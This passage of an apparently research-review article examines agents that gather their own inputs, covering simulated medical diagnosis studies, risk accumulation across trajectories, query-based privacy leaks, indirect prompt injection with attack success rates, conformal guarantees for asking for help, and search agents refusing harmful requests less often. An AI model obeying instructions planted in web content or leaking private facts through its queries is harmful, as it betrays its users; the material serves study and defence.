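The physicians worked under unfavourable conditions. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They could not consult the specialists who would normally see such patients, or use search engines, because the published cases are online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case, and the best got 41% right.

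The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI results in the table cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers to those cases.

### The 2026 results

Microsoft published an updated study in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

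Park's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a report by a Korean news site, adds that physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the hard cases. Access to textbooks and internet searches therefore seems to narrow MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47. On the emergency cases, the lead was 33 points. The preprint's restrictions on physicians and its choice of rare cases evidently exaggerated the gap, but it remains large.

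Park also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the study's doctors were internists and general practitioners, while hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues had already asked in the preprint whether the right comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Generalists are a reasonable standard for judging whether MAI-DxO could help a lone doctor in a remote clinic, but a poor one for judging whether it diagnoses rare diseases better than a hospital does.

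### No comparison with the whole case

One version of MAI-DxO answers from the opening summary alone, so it can be compared with versions that gather more information. But no version receives the whole case at the start, so the preprint has no comparison between gathering information and having all of it from the beginning.

The models that ordered few tests were right in about 30% to 50% of cases, while those that ordered many were right in 70% to 79%. Nori and colleagues take this as a sign that gathering information remains crucial. But these were different models, and the ones that ordered more tests may also have reasoned better about the results.

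A full-information comparison would also be harder to interpret in medicine than in arithmetic. A complete case file usually contains results only from tests that the treating doctors chose to run. If a model given this file beat the same model gathering its own information, part of the difference would reflect the doctors' skill in choosing tests.

### MIRA in simulated emergency departments

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested an agent called MIRA on more ordinary illnesses. They used the records of 574 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung.

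MIRA uses GPT-4o to run the case and an OpenAI reasoning model, o1-preview, to plan its steps. It starts with only the patient's main symptom. It then questions a simulated patient, played by another model that answers from the real patient's documented history, and orders examinations, blood tests and scans through a test copy of a hospital record system. It can also prescribe drugs and schedule operations. A case ends when MIRA admits the patient with a diagnosis, which it must do within 20 turns of conversation.

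MIRA's diagnosis was right in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed only 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis, but scored 72.4% on pneumonia and 77.6% on urinary tract infections. Ferber and colleagues also gave 311 of the cases to two groups of physicians, who used the same tools and questioned the same simulated patient:

| | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Six physicians of mixed seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
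| Right diagnoses | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Cases with a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of the recorded blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

MIRA requested more examinations and blood tests than either group, though the physicians ordered slightly more scans. Its lead could therefore come from having more information, from reasoning better about it, or both. Giving the physicians the findings MIRA had gathered and asking them for a diagnosis could have separated these explanations.

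The interface may also have favoured the agent. Blood tests had to be selected one by one from a list of 246, not in the panels that doctors usually order. Ferber and colleagues did this to make the task harder for MIRA, but selecting dozens of items is more tedious for a person than for a language model. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the task was "optimized for an AI agent not a human" (Kather, peer review file, 2026).

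The cases were also easier than those an emergency department sees on an average day because of how Ferber and colleagues selected them. They kept only patients whose discharge diagnosis matched the emergency department's diagnosis on admission. This ensured that the first day's records contained enough evidence for a diagnosis, but it excluded patients whose first doctors had been seriously mistaken. Two physicians then reviewed 600 cases and removed 26 that lacked essential evidence. For pancreatic cancer, MIRA and the physicians could also read earlier results, which in some cases already confirmed the disease.

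### Tests that nobody ran on the real patient

An agent that chooses its own tests will sometimes order one the patient never had. The two simulations handle this differently, and each method can distort the results.

In MIRA's simulation, the agent learns that the result is unavailable. Kather's supplement to the paper (2026) shows an order for many blood tests in which albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer come back as "N/A". Doctors use D-dimer to help rule out blood clots, so a missing result may mean that the treating doctors did not suspect one. The agent also has to go without a result it may have had good reason to request.

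Nori and colleagues first tried the same approach but abandoned it because a reply of "Not Available" revealed which requests the original doctors had not made and discouraged other valid ways of reaching the diagnosis. Their gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

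This fills in missing results, but the model that invents them has access to the correct diagnosis. The invented results are likely to fit the disease more neatly than real ones would, because real tests produce false positives and miss diseases. An agent that orders many unusual tests might therefore see less contradictory evidence in the simulation than in a hospital. The physicians' review can't determine whether this happens, because nobody knows what the real tests would have shown.

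### Earlier experiments with the facts supplied

Several earlier studies did compare models that had to gather medical facts with models that received them. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested open models based on Llama 2, using 2,400 cases from the database that MIRA's developers later used. Each patient had one of four abdominal conditions. The models made fewer correct diagnoses when they had to request each examination and test than when they received all the results at once. Even with all the results, they did worse than doctors.

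*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) removed most of the facts from multiple-choice medical exam questions and let a model ask a simulated patient for them. Simply prompting a model to ask questions could make its answers worse than answering immediately from the same opening facts. Adding a step in which the model judged whether it was confident enough to answer improved the results, but the model still did worse than when it was given all the facts.

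*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks* (2025), by Johri, Jeong and colleagues, introduced CRAFT-MD, a test that replaces written case summaries with conversations. GPT-4 named the right disease in about 49% of cases when it read the summary, but only about 26% when it had to question a simulated patient. The drop could have several causes, including questions the model didn't ask and trouble piecing together facts from a conversation.

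Newer agents are much more accurate, but studies of them have not shown that this loss has disappeared. MIRA scored 88.9% on cases from the database that Hager and colleagues used, prepared in a similar way. But four of its eight conditions differ from theirs, and it did not attempt the same cases with all the results supplied. Its score therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy it loses by having to gather information.

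HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study of recent models that were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. This weakness should matter more for an agent that gathers its own information, because the list determines which tests it orders. A model that is given the complete case file can still recognize a disease it would not have thought to test for.

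The evidence on how well models reason early in a case is more encouraging. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital, and it matched and often outperformed doctors. epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), identifies the model as o1 and suggests that such models may be especially useful early on, when information is limited. Diagnosing from limited facts is an important part of gathering information, but the researchers did not test whether the model would choose the right next question.

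Developers have also begun to train models for the whole diagnostic process. *DxDirector* presents a 7-billion-parameter model that starts from a patient's vague complaint and directs the diagnosis. The stated reason is that existing models usually depend on complete clinical information, which is seldom available at the start of a real case.

### When members of the public consult a model

In most of these simulations, the AI system decides what to ask, and the simulated patient answers direct questions accurately. When people consult a chatbot about their own health, they decide what to mention and when to stop, so they control much of the information it receives.

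Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 people in the UK (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Participants read a description of a medical situation and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

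The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the written scenarios directly. Participants who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care.

The drop of about 60 points has more than one cause. Participants often left out important details, and the models did not always ask for them. Participants also failed to adopt correct suggestions that appeared in the conversation. Better questions from the models could reduce the first problem but might not help with the second.

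Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants, and found that these simulations did not predict how real people would fail. This is a reason for caution about results obtained only with simulated patients, including those for MAI-DxO and MIRA. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more and better questions.

### What the simulations leave out

In the hand sanitizer case, the simulated patient confessed after one direct question, but a real patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal might well have denied it. An agent that has learned to rely on such answers could rule out the right diagnosis.

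Ferber and colleagues began to address this problem by varying how the simulated patient behaved. Some patients were very anxious, some were convinced that they were healthy or had cancer, and some spoke only German or French. In another condition, they changed the patient's sex. MIRA's accuracy fell by between 1 and 10 points, with the largest drop when the sex changed. None of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But each condition had only 80 cases, and the results for anxious patients don't rule out a meaningful loss of more than seven points.

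The AI systems also do not examine patients. When MIRA requests a physical examination, it receives the findings a doctor recorded after examining the real patient. In a hospital, a person would have to carry out the examination and describe the findings accurately. Someone who sees the patient may also notice pallor, confusion or distress without being asked, but the agent learns about these only if they are in the record and it makes the right request.

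Test results arrive immediately in both simulations, but real patients may get worse while they wait, so a doctor sometimes has to treat before the best test comes back. Doctors also learn from changes over time, for example by repeating a blood test to see whether a value is rising. MIRA's simulation contains only the earliest result of each test, so the agent can't do this. In the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, the price of a test stands in for discomfort, danger and delay, though a cheap test can still be risky.

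Every patient in the benchmark is seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. This matters because ordering more tests creates more chances for false alarms. Ferber and colleagues tested a modified version of MIRA on 80 cases, about half of them patients who could safely go home. It never sent home a patient who needed admission, but it recommended admission for 30% of the patients with lung clots who did not need it.

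Reviewers of the first version of the MIRA paper raised several of these points. One reviewer, in Kather's peer review file, noted that every case fitted one of eight single diagnoses, while emergency patients often have several illnesses at once or symptoms that fit no clear pattern. Ferber and colleagues responded to some of the criticism before publication, for example by adding the group of board-certified physicians, since the first version had compared MIRA only with the mixed group.

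None of these simulations can show whether patients would recover more often or suffer less harm, because a correct diagnosis may come too late or may not change the treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about the *Science* results. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to test MAI-DxO with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

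## How safety analysis changes when a model selects its inputs

Researchers who test an AI system on simulated patients mainly want to know how often it is right. A safety analyst wants to know how often a system does harm. For fixed-input inference, the analyst can collect inputs like those the system will receive in use, run the system on each one and count the unsafe answers. If p(x) is the probability of input x, the rate to estimate is

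P(unsafe answer) = Σ p(x) × P(unsafe answer | x)

The model affects only the second factor, because other people choose the inputs. If 1,000 randomly drawn inputs produce no unsafe answer, the analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe answers is below 0.3%. A new version of the model needs a new test, but the analyst can reuse the same 1,000 inputs.

### The probability of a trajectory

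For an agent that gathers information, x is only the opening request, and the answer is the last of its actions. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), each action is a random draw whose probabilities depend on the request and on everything the agent has done and seen so far. Multiplying these probabilities by those of the environment's replies gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

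P(τ | x) = Π π(a_t | x, history) × E(o_t | x, history, a_t)

Here Π is the product over all steps, π is the agent's policy, and a_t and o_t are the action and observation at step t. The history contains all earlier actions and observations. E describes the environment, including the search engine, the websites and anyone who answers the agent's questions. The probability of harm is the sum of P(τ | x) over all harmful trajectories, averaged over the requests.

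When a model selects its inputs, its policy helps determine what it reads. Suppose a driver asks whether a brake noise is dangerous, and the agent consults a repair manual 70% of the time and a web forum 30% of the time. If the manual misleads it in 1% of cases and the forum in 10%, the agent reads something misleading 3.7% of the time. If retraining makes it choose the forum 60% of the time, this rises to 6.4%, although neither source has changed. An analyst can't detect this increase by replaying the old observations, because the retrained agent would have made different queries.

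A safety result applies to a specific combination of model, tools and environment. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which divides a question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the effect arose because the scaffold left the multiple-choice options out of most copies' prompts, which changed the test. The benchmarks tested answers to questions and did not cover harmful use of tools.

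Testing in a realistic environment solves only part of the problem. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents simulated environments for safety tests, acknowledges that simulations cannot fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real deployments.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that testing a model on someone else's inputs can greatly understate how many mistakes it will make when it acts for itself. If a model trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake with probability ε on the inputs the expert meets, it can average as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting for itself. With ε = 0.1% and T = 50, that is 2.5 mistakes per run, compared with the 0.05 we would get by multiplying ε by T. This is because one mistake can take the model to inputs the expert never met, where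 it may go wrong at every remaining step.

This is the worst case. The total grows only in proportion to T if ε is the error rate on the inputs the model reaches and a few good actions are enough to recover from any mistake. Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act, record the inputs it reaches, have the expert label them, and retrain the model on all the data. A safety test can use the first two steps, collecting its inputs from the agent's own runs.

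### Queries as outputs

The agent sends each query before the user sees an answer, so the query is an output that can itself do harm. It can disclose private facts, change a system or cost money.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure with 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's private documents and the public web. In one example, an agent twice searches the web for the 2020 traffic growth of a company called Lee's Market. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a third search about something else. No single search reveals the company's traffic growth, but an observer who sees all three can infer it.

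The experimenters gave a second language model only the agent's web queries and had it guess private facts. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, before and after two kinds of training:

| Version | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked a private fact | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve the tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

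Training for accuracy alone made the leaks worse, partly because the agent searched more. Telling the original model to protect privacy reduced leaks only to 25.5%. The privacy training worked mainly by changing how the agent worded its queries. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, inferred more from the same kind of queries and, in a smaller sample, found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs. All these figures assume an observer who sees every query in order, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

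Some queries alter the thing the agent is investigating. For example, an agent may have to place an order to find out whether a discount code works. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. An analyst who knows only the probability of each mistake can't tell which would be harder to undo.

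A review of the final answer can miss all of this. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, separate the failures in accepted runs into two parts:

accepted runs with any failure = accepted runs with a visible failure in the answer + accepted runs with only an earlier failure

Suppose a reviewer accepts 1,000 answers from an agent. Ten contain an error, and another 30 followed a search that leaked a secret. Checking only the answers would give a failure rate of 1%, but the true rate is 4%. According to *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), safety tests have therefore been moving from single responses to complete records of what an agent did.

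### Inputs that outsiders write

Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can write part of what an agent reads. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in such material to redirect the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when researchers generally assumed that attackers would type instructions directly into the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source the agent consults. The source has no authority to instruct the agent, but its words enter the same prompt as the user's, and the model may obey them.

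A repair forum could contain hidden text that tells agents to recommend a particular garage. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports real websites with instructions meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which every model tested was vulnerable.

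The danger depends heavily on the environment. VentureBeat describes tests in which all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200.

The statistics used for fixed inputs are also less reliable when there are attackers, because attackers don't choose their pages at random. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. But an attacker can search for an attack that works and then use it repeatedly. Willison (2026), a software developer, likewise says that someone with a more sophisticated method might still succeed after 6,000 attempts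 failed in another test.

The agent's own confidence cannot reliably warn of an attack either. Lin and colleagues point out that a planted instruction can influence the confidence a model reports as well as its action. Running the model several times and comparing the results may not help, since every run contains the same instruction.

### How risk accumulates

Suppose each page an agent reads has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. If the pages are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n pages is

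1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

The risk is 1.0% for 10 pages, 4.9% for 50 and 18.1% for 200. The agent's stopping rule determines how many pages it reads, so a change that makes the agent search longer raises the risk even if every page is as safe as before.

Independence is doubtful because the same model reads every page, and one search often returns related pages. If the average risk per page is 0.1%, the total risk for 50 pages must lie between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks, which here means between 0.1% and 5%. Opoku and Banahene use these limits to trace where a run's risk comes from. Assuming independence gives 4.9%, which is close to the upper limit, so clustering can lower the total a great deal and nothing can raise it much. For instance, if 1% of requests concern a topic on which each page has a 10% risk, and all other requests are safe, the average is still 0.1% per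 page. The chance of harm over 50 pages is then only 1.0%, but people who ask about that topic are almost certain to be harmed.

Repeated attacks show this clustering. In a test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38.2% with ten attempts and 99.2% with 100. Apparently, repeated attacks keep failing in some situations but soon succeed in others.

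Lin and colleagues found similar clustering when two models carried out ordinary household tasks in a text-based simulation. A step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had, so after the first few steps, multiplying the success rates of the separate steps underestimated the agents' reliability. The correct calculation multiplies the chances that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. These chances are hard to measure for late steps because few runs reach them without a failure.

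The 0.1% figure may be too low for the pages the agent actually reaches, which can push the total risk far above 5%. A misleading page can supply the words for the next query, which then finds worse pages, and an attacker can design a page to appear in the searches agents make. If the risk on those pages is 1% each, the total for 50 independent pages is 39.5%. An analyst who measured the risk on randomly chosen pages would underestimate it.

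Multiplying an agent's stated confidence at each step can overestimate how often it gets every step right, so that rate has to be measured. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four questions, the product of its stated confidences implied that it would get 65% to 91% of the chains entirely right, depending on the condition. It actually got 29% to 42% right, and most of the gap came from overconfidence about the individual questions.

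### When gathering makes output safer

Answering immediately can also cause harm that a query could prevent. For example, a request for help starting a car without its key may come from the owner or from a thief. A system with a fixed input has to treat both alike, while an agent can first ask about the situation. Because a thief can lie, asking is better at preventing misunderstandings than at stopping malicious use.

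Before giving advice, an agent can also check a fact, such as what a warning light means on a particular car. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) counts an action as correct only if the agent first made the required checks. Its automatic evaluator verifies this by replaying the agent's trajectory, so a lucky guess does not pass.

While gathering information, an agent may also find that it should not answer or act. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents become safer when they can choose to quit a task. But the agent has to recognise when to quit or decline, and Xie and colleagues found that searching made models slightly less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

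Gathering information reduces the total risk only if it prevents more harm than it adds. Suppose advice from memory is harmful 6% of the time, advice based on research is harmful 1% of the time, and each page read adds an independent 0.1% risk of harm. With 20 pages the total risk is 3.0%, half that of answering from memory. With 100 pages it is 10.4%, and the two options carry equal risk at about 52 pages.

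Lin and colleagues express the decision at any point in a run as a difference:

advantage of intervening = expected result if the agent asks, checks or stops − expected result if it continues

This resembles Howard's value of information, with safety counted as part of the outcome. The right decision can therefore differ between two runs with the same probability of failure. If the next action is easy to undo, the agent may as well try it, but it should check before doing something irreversible.

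### A guarantee for asking

These calculations need probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a guarantee without them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

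The language model proposes up to four actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate ε and then follows these steps:

1. Collect N example scenarios, called the calibration set, and label the right action in each.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
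4. In a new scenario, keep every option in which the model has a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

The theorem states that

P(the right action is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose the model's confidence in the right action across nine examples was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The designer accepts a failure rate of 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-lowest score, which is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The robot therefore keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both options and asks. If the model gives them 0.80 and 0.15, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

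The proof depends on exchangeability, meaning the order of the cases carries no information. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It falls in the lowest eight places 80% of the time, and in those cases the robot keeps the right action. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails in at most 20% of scenarios.

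The method can meet its target even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the method still met its 85% target but asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for a better model.

However, the guarantee is an average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that easy cases can hide failures on hard ones. A robot that is right in 95% of common scenarios and 45% of rare ones meets an 85% target if a fifth of the scenarios are rare.

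### Several steps and changed agents

The basic method fails for an agent that acts several times, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. Applying the method separately at each step is not enough. Even if ten steps were independent and each had a 90% guarantee, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time.

Ren and colleagues solve this by treating a whole sequence of steps as one example, scored by the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step. If that lowest value passes the threshold, every step passes, so the robot can apply the same threshold at each step without knowing what later steps will be, and the guarantee covers the entire run.

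They tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The target was 75%. The comparison rule kept adding options until the model's total confidence passed a set level, which the experimenters tuned so that its plans were right equally often:

| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 76% | 74% | 92% |
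| Total-confidence rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The method met its target for plans, but the robot needed help in nearly every trial. The guarantee also assumes that the robot perceives objects correctly and can carry out its plan. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) extends this approach by training the planning model itself, and likewise scores a whole mission by its worst step.

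Treating the run as one example allows the steps within it to depend on each other in any way, but new runs must still resemble the calibration runs. A change in the agent's policy can break this condition. If designers retrain the robot in the nine-example case to inspect the counter from unusual angles, and its confidence in the right action falls below 0.30 in half of all scenarios, it keeps the right action only 50% of the time, although the calculation still gives 80%.

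*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) introduced the term "feedback covariate shift" for cases where the data used to build a system affect which inputs it receives next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extended the analysis to agents that choose their data over many steps.

Recalibrating with the robot's own experience can introduce another bias. If the robot learns the right action only when it asks, its new examples will all be scenarios it found ambiguous. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) distinguishes between a guarantee that covers only the cases a system selects and one that covers all the cases it encounters.

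### Guarantees for agents that change

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the fact that designers know how the agent's policy has changed, even if they don't know how the world will respond. They weight each result from a safe old policy by how much more often the new policy would take the same action:

risk of new policy = average over the old data of [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × loss

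Suppose the old policy opens unfamiliar websites in 10% of cases and the new one in 40%. If unfamiliar sites cause harm 2% of the time and familiar ones 0.1%, the estimated risk rises from 0.29% to 0.86%. A user who tolerates a 0.5% risk could let the agent open unfamiliar sites in about 21% of cases. The method limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one, and adds a margin because the old data are finite.

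The guarantee requires that the environment stay the same, and old data contain no information about actions the old policy never took. When trajectories are long, a handful of old runs can also dominate the estimate. If a new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 actions in a run, that run's weight is multiplied by more than 9,000. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, the selection of training data and the design of biological molecules, but not on web search.

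Opoku and Banahene apply a conformal rule to search agents and other agents that use tools. Their software scores the risk of every step, combines the scores, and accepts a run only if the combined score is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches again, declines to answer, or calls in a person. With 199 calibration runs and a target of 5%, the designer picks the highest threshold at which the software would have accepted no more than nine failed runs, since (1 + 9) / 200 = 5%.

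The 5% is a share of all runs, including those the software rejects. If the software accepts only a fifth of runs, as many as 25% of the accepted ones could be failures without breaking the guarantee. An attacker who studies the agent after calibration makes new runs unlike those used for calibration, so the theorem doesn't cover such attacks.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) lets the user make the final choice. It generates several complete runs of a web task and selects a set that contains, with a chosen probability, at least one run that a language model judges successful. The agent could first carry out these runs in a simulation and show them to the user as plans, so that a mistake in booking a hotel would cost nothing.

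## Experiments on harmful and manipulated output from search agents

A language model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when it can search. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, measured how often this happens. (An earlier example of the fixed-retrieval comparison came from a different paper called *SafeSearch*, by Dong, Guo and colleagues, whose results follow later.) Zhan and colleagues gave harmful requests to three kinds of system: a model without search, a pipeline that always looked up the user's exact words in Wikipedia, and an agent that could search Wikipedia up to three times or not at all. A second model judged the answers. These are the harmful-response rates for 313 requests from a test called StrongREJECT:

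| Model | No search | Always retrieves | Chooses whether to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

Mistral-NeMo was the safest model without search, but as an agent it gave harmful answers to about 35 requests instead of six. The rates for the two smaller Qwen models also rose sharply, while Qwen2.5-14B's hardly changed.

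However, the fixed-retrieval pipeline was more harmful than the agent in ten of twelve comparisons, covering three sets of requests and four models, and tied in one. Zhan and colleagues explain that the agent can decide not to search, while the pipeline adds documents to every prompt. On two of the three sets, harmful answers were rarest when the agent had not searched and most common when at least one of its queries was itself unsafe. This correlation does not show that skipping the search makes answers safer, because an agent that recognises a request as harmful may both skip the search and refuse.

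The third set contained requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, for example as role play. All the systems gave harmful answers to more than half of these, and search made little difference.

### What the retrieved documents contribute

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that harmful information in the retrieved documents explains only a small part of the increase in harmful answers. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2% with retrieval, although 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs contained nothing judged harmful. The rate was 7.9% with these safe sets and 31.5% with unsafe ones, but safe sets were so much more common that they accompanied 82% of the model's harmful answers.

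An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes used harmless information for harmful ends. For example, it used an article on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. At other times it added harmful details from its own memory, although it was told to use only the documents. The effect varied widely between models. With safe documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

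In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five models as agents with access to Wikipedia or the open web. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without search, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% and 63% with two web agents. With instructions to consider safety before searching and answering, the agents refused between 68% and 73%. Each figure has a margin of error of eight to ten points, but the other four models also refused less often with search.

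Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They found that a single retrieved document had almost the full effect, and that adding more documents or making searches more accurate changed it little. But these tests used one small model and did not vary whether the documents were related to the harmful subject.

They also say that search agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have had their refusals removed. This holds for several of their social bias tests. But on both sets of harmful requests, the uncensored version scored lower on safety than every search agent for three of the four models that had such a version.

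Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, varied the documents directly. They wrote harmful questions that a Wikipedia article answers, then gave five models no documents, a set including that article, a set on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless articles. These are the shares of 346 questions for which a model gave the correct harmful information:

| Model | No documents | Answer included | On topic only | Random |
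|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer may be harmless if it describes a historical event or comes with warnings, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on each response. By that measure, all five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. When the documents were on topic but did not contain the answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses clearly more often than with no documents, and Phi-4 slightly more often. The other three models' rates were about the same as with no documents, or lower.

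The results with random documents count against Yu and colleagues' broad claim, because an effect independent of content should have appeared with those documents too. They don't refute it entirely, since Yu and colleagues' agents were also told to search and then answer, and those instructions alone may weaken refusals. An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can lead to harmful answers holds for only some models.

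Random documents also changed why models refused. Without documents, Phi-4 declined one question because the subject was dangerous. With random articles about gardening, its refusal mentioned only that the documents lacked the information. Refusing for lack of information protects users of a fixed pipeline, but an agent that lacks information can search again.

The absolute rates depend on the classifier. The three classifiers labeled 14%, 17% and 20% of the same responses as harmful and agreed only moderately about which ones, but the differences between conditions were similar for all three.

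### The same page delivered in different ways

These studies compare different documents, so they cannot show whether fetching a page is more dangerous than receiving it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this with AgentREVEAL, a same-observations comparison. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and saved a copy of each page, so that every condition used identical text. The conditions were:

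- Control: the model receives only the request.
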